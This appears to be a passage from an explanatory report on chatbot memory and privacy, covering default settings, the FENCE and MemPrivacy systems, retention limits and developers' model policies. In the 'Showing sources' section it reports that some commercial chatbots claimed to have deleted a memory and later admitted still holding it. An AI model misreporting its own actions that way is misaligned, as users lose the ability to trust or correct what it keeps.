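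There seems to be no comparable published experiment on chatbot memory. The nearest figure is the 7% of Malki's respondents who had opted out of AI training.

Both sides use this kind of evidence. Opponents of automatic memory say that few people will switch it off, so leaving it on tells a company nothing about what they want. Supporters say that few people will switch on a feature they have never tried, so an opt-in would deprive many people of something useful. Both are probably right, and some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Let w be the share of users who would want memory if they understood it, and let a be the share who change a setting that doesn't suit them. If memory starts on, the share of users who end up with memory they don't want is

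(1 − w)(1 − a)

If it starts off, the share who end up without memory they would like is

w(1 − a)

Suppose 70% of users would want memory and 7% change unsuitable settings. Starting with memory on leaves about 28% of users with the wrong setting, and starting with it off leaves about 65%. That looks like a strong case for "on". But the two mistakes aren't equally bad. Someone who lacks memory has to retype things, while someone who has it unwillingly may find an illness mentioned in a work email. If unwanted memory is k times as bad as missing memory, starting with it on does less harm only when

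w > k / (1 + k)

If unwanted memory is three times as bad as lacking wanted memory, "on" is the better default only when more than 75% of users want it, so in the example "off" becomes the better default. People's reluctance to change settings makes the choice of default more important, but it doesn't favour either answer as long as it is the same in both directions. The better default depends on how many people want memory, which no published survey seems to have measured, and on how bad an unwanted memory is. Unwanted memory of a psychiatric diagnosis is so much worse than unwanted memory of a liking for short answers that a single default for both is hard to defend.

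Asking everyone at the start would avoid much of the problem if people understood the question. Some evidence suggests that people do choose when shown the choice. Xu and colleagues had 15 people set up FENCE, a prototype chatbot that keeps chosen subjects out of memory. All 15 categories of sensitive information were selected by default, and 11 people changed the selection, though they probably paid more attention in a study than they would at home. The same people also used a chatbot with an ordinary memory page and had to deal with something they didn't want remembered. Only three found the page without help. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. They already had a reason to look for the page, so an opt-out on a settings page probably helps everyone else even less.

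OpenAI could answer much of this question with data it already has. It asked free users in Europe whether they wanted memory of past chats, but turned it on by default for free users elsewhere. Comparing the share of users in Europe who accepted with the share elsewhere who later switched it off would show how much the default affects users' choices. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published either figure.

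### Keeping some subjects out

Xu and colleagues built FENCE around the list of things that 146 US adults had wanted an AI to forget. Its 15 categories fall roughly into five groups:

- **Identity:** identifying details, cultural and ethnic background, ideological beliefs, and career-sensitive information
- **The body:** health, and intimate or sexual information
- **Money and law:** finances, and legal or administrative proceedings
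- **Other people:** romantic relationships, family and close relations, and tense relationships with friends or colleagues
- **Inner life and experiences:** emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, traumatic events, and stigmatised activities

Whether a user wants a chatbot to remember something can depend more on the details than on the subject. A user may be happy for it to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

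FENCE checks each message with a small language model running on the local computer. If a message matches a category the user has protected, the whole conversation becomes "vanishing". The chatbot can still use the information to answer, but nothing from the conversation enters memory, and the conversation is deleted after 24 hours unless the user extends this to three days or a week. The user can instead keep the conversation in the history but out of memory, or treat it as an ordinary chat. This helps people who realise only after typing something that they don't want it kept.

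Twelve of the 15 participants found FENCE easier to understand than ordinary memory, and ten found it more trustworthy. The sessions lasted about an hour and used invented situations based on each person's experience, so they don't show whether people would still like FENCE after months of false alarms.

False warnings about sensitive messages could be common. Xu and colleagues tested four models on 1,300 messages that three researchers had labelled by category. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94% of the sensitive labels, but about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. The smaller Qwen model used in FENCE found 82%, with a similar share of wrong labels. Sensitive messages are probably rarer in everyday use than in this test, which would make a larger share of the warnings false.

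Xu and colleagues think a chatbot should err toward leaving a memory out, since a user can add a missing one later but can't easily undo an unwanted one. That holds for most memories, but a missing note about an allergy could make someone ill before they notice the gap. The researchers accept that a user may want health kept out of memory in general and still want the chatbot to remember an allergy. Their participants found other problems with broad rules. One, who writes fiction, wouldn't want the chatbot to lose a character's traumatic past, and pointed out that some chats run for months, so one sensitive remark could keep a lot of harmless material out of memory.

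Claude's default exclusions work somewhat like this, but Anthropic chose the categories for everyone, whereas FENCE's users could change theirs.

### Keeping details on the user's device

A company can't misuse or hand over what it never receives. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a cloud chatbot remember a user without seeing the most private details. A small model on the user's device replaces private details in each message with labels such as "EMAIL_1" and keeps a list of what each label stands for. The cloud service stores and searches the labelled text as usual, and the device puts the real details into the replies.

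MemPrivacy sorts information into four levels. The lowest is ordinary preferences, which it doesn't hide. The second is details that identify someone, such as a name or address, and the third is information that could do serious harm if it leaked, such as medical and financial records. The highest is passwords, access keys and anything else a thief could use immediately. Users can choose to hide the top three levels or only the most dangerous.

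The researchers built a test from the conversations of 200 invented users, which contain more than 155,000 private details, and kept 40 of the users for the final evaluation. On this test, the best MemPrivacy model scored 86% at finding and classifying private details, against 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest general model. On PersonaMem-v2, an existing test of personalisation, the MemPrivacy model scored 94%, against 92% for the best general model. These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the details a model finds with how many of its findings are correct.

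They then measured how much hiding the details harmed the chatbot's answers. The table shows the results for one memory service, Mem0, on the researchers' own test.

| What the cloud service received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything, unprotected | 68.6% |
| Labels that show the type of detail, such as "EMAIL_1" | 67.9% |
| Labels that don't show the type | 63.9% |
| Details blacked out | 26.8% |

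Across three memory services and both tests, MemPrivacy lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points when it hid all three protected levels. These are good results, but they show less about privacy than they seem to. Chen and colleagues define the risk as the chance that an attacker can recover any private detail at all, but they measure how well the model finds details and don't run an attack. If a detector catches 95% of details and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all of a user's 50 private details is

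0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

So at least one would almost certainly reach the cloud. That is still far better than sending all 50.

The labels also work best for details that the chatbot only has to repeat. An email address can go into a form without the cloud model reading it. But if the woman with coeliac disease asks for a restaurant, a cloud model that receives only "HEALTH_1" in place of her diagnosis cannot tailor its suggestions to a gluten-free diet. She could lower the protection so that the model receives her diagnosis, but then the company would have it too.

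MemPrivacy usually took between half a second and two seconds per message, but the researchers timed it on a data-centre chip, not a phone. They work at the memory-software developer MemTensor, the phone maker HONOR and Tongji University, so the two companies have a commercial interest in the approach. A chatbot that runs entirely on the user's device would hide more information, but the models that fit on a phone are weaker.

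### Other limits

Other limits are already in products, but there is hardly any research on how well they work for users.

With visible recall, users can see when the chatbot looks something up. Claude shows on screen when it searches old chats, and Anthropic says Claude links to the conversations it used, where the user can delete them. The diary-companion study by Sumida and colleagues gives this design some indirect support, because users gained more from replies that picked up on their own references than from unprompted reminders. The drawback is that users have to think to ask.

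Project memory keeps a note about one part of a user's life from distorting answers about another, as often happened in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. But users have to sort their conversations into projects, and many questions belong to more than one. For example, a question about working part-time during cancer treatment involves health, work and money.

Asking users each time a note is saved gives them the most control over what is kept, but it could quickly become tiresome. At the rate Dash and colleagues measured in chats where ChatGPT saved anything, users would be asked four times in a 44-message chat. Half of the people in Taheri's study who discussed a similar control turned it down. Claude's approach is less demanding because it asks only once, and only about sensitive subjects.

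Expiry dates are meant to remove notes that have gone out of date. Some organisations that use Claude limit how long they keep chats, and in Claude's newer version the limit also applies to their members' memories outside projects. Claude deletes any entry that hasn't been updated within that period. This is easy to explain, but the facts that never need updating are deleted first. A note about a lifelong disease would disappear while a note about last week's bad mood stayed. It would make more sense to give each kind of note its own expiry period.

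Showing sources lets users trace a strange answer to the note behind it, but only after the chatbot has used the note. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot when the memory was hidden from them and raised it when they could see it. The record of memory use needs to come from the software that manages memory, because the model's own account can be wrong. One of Xu's participants asked a chatbot to forget a phone number and tested whether it had, but still didn't believe it because the number was on screen in the same chat. Bogen's team at CDT found that commercial chatbots sometimes said they had removed a memory, then said when questioned further that they still had it and were only holding it back. A reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT couldn't, so it may not happen often.

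| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs the user | How well researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible recall | Old chats shaping answers unnoticed | Has to think of asking | Indirect evidence from one field study |
| Separate project memory | Details crossing between parts of life | Has to sort chats | Model tests show the problem; no user trial of the fix |
| Excluding sensitive topics | The most harmful notes | Retyping, and false alarms | 15 people, one session each |
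| Asking at the moment of saving | Notes the user didn't expect | Frequent interruptions | Interviews only |
| Expiry dates | Notes that have gone out of date | May lose facts that are still true | No user trial |
| Showing sources | Mistakes the user can't trace | Has to check, after the fact | One study of people's opinions, cited by Xu and colleagues |
| Keeping details on the device | The company holding them | Weaker answers when the detail matters | Invented users; no attack or user trial |

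A chatbot could combine these limits by remembering ordinary preferences automatically, leaving out health information until the user agrees, and showing its sources either way. Joshi warns that even with such controls, a chatbot may not follow a memory it has saved correctly. She told ChatGPT several times to ask her questions one at a time. It saved the instruction but still didn't follow it reliably.

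### What developers tell their models

Limits on storage don't determine what a model should do with a note it already has. OpenAI and Anthropic treat this question differently in their published documents on how their models should behave.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) tells models not to make unprompted personal comments, including about sensitive matters such as a medical condition, but it doesn't forbid them from using what they know. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions are incomplete, a model often has to fill in the details itself, while taking care over effects in the real world. So a model that knows about the coeliac disease could choose a gluten-free restaurant without being told to, but shouldn't start remarking on her health. OpenAI also commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or time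 spent in the app. That commitment covers what the model writes, but not necessarily what the company stores or which ads it places nearby. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's constitution*, rely more on the model's judgement. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should weigh privacy among many other values, and care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate request. There is no separate rule for remembered details, so these general values apply to them. This leaves more room for unusual cases, such as a grieving user who would be hurt if the chatbot behaved as though nothing had happened. But it is harder to check whether the model complied, because two people can weigh the same values and disagree about the answer.

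In the HUSH-Bench test, OpenAI's model used users' sensitive history much less than Anthropic's Claude did, and OpenAI's more specific rule may be part of the reason. But the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which neither company's document covers, scored in the same range as Claude, so the test can't separate the effect of a written rule from that of the rest of a company's training.

### A gift for a friend's baby

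Suppose a woman mentions a miscarriage to her chatbot and, some months later, asks it for gift ideas for the first birthday of a friend's baby. She probably wants only a list of presents. The chatbot can give her that list under all four positions, but each requires different things to go right.

If memory is on unless she refuses it, the note about the miscarriage may reach the model along with her question. The model then has to ignore the note. If it opens with sympathy or suggests a keepsake for her own loss, it could turn a cheerful errand into a painful one. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) recalls a similar case from about a decade before chatbot memory became common. Facebook showed a father an automatic "Year in Review" video he hadn't asked for, with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer. The pictures weren't secret or false,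 so a rule against disclosing private information to others wouldn't have helped. Some people in the woman's position might welcome a little tact, such as a suggestion to order online instead of walking round baby shops, but one old remark isn't enough to establish whether she is one of them.

If the company had asked her first, the result might have been the same. She might have agreed to memory in January so that the chatbot would remember her recipes, and that agreement would also cover what she said in March about the miscarriage. A general opt-in protects people who say no, but to protect her, the company would need to ask separately about sensitive subjects, as Claude does, or let her choose categories, as FENCE does.

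If the chatbot searches past chats only when she asks, the miscarriage stays out of the conversation. She loses very little, because good gift suggestions depend mostly on the baby's age and her budget, which she can type in a few words. The miscarriage could still come up if she asks what she gave her friend when the baby was born, because the search might return a chat about both her friend's pregnancy and her own loss. She would at least see that the chatbot had searched.

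If memory is divided by area of life, the result depends on where the system put the remark. A miscarriage concerns health, but also family and grief. If she mentioned it while asking how to get through the same friend's baby shower, a system that files each conversation as a whole would probably put it with the friend, and would then retrieve it when she asked for gift ideas. Joshi's rule would work better, because asking for gift ideas isn't asking for health advice. But the system would have to recognise the remark as health information even though the conversation was about a party.

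Keeping sensitive subjects out of memory could also make things worse for her. Before the miscarriage, she may have told the chatbot that she was decorating a nursery, which a health filter could easily miss because it sounds like home improvement. When she later mentions the miscarriage, the filter keeps it out of memory, so the older note stays uncorrected. When she asks for baby present ideas, the chatbot might then suggest buying the same things for her own baby. To prevent this, the system would have to delete the nursery note when she mentions the miscarriage, without recording why.
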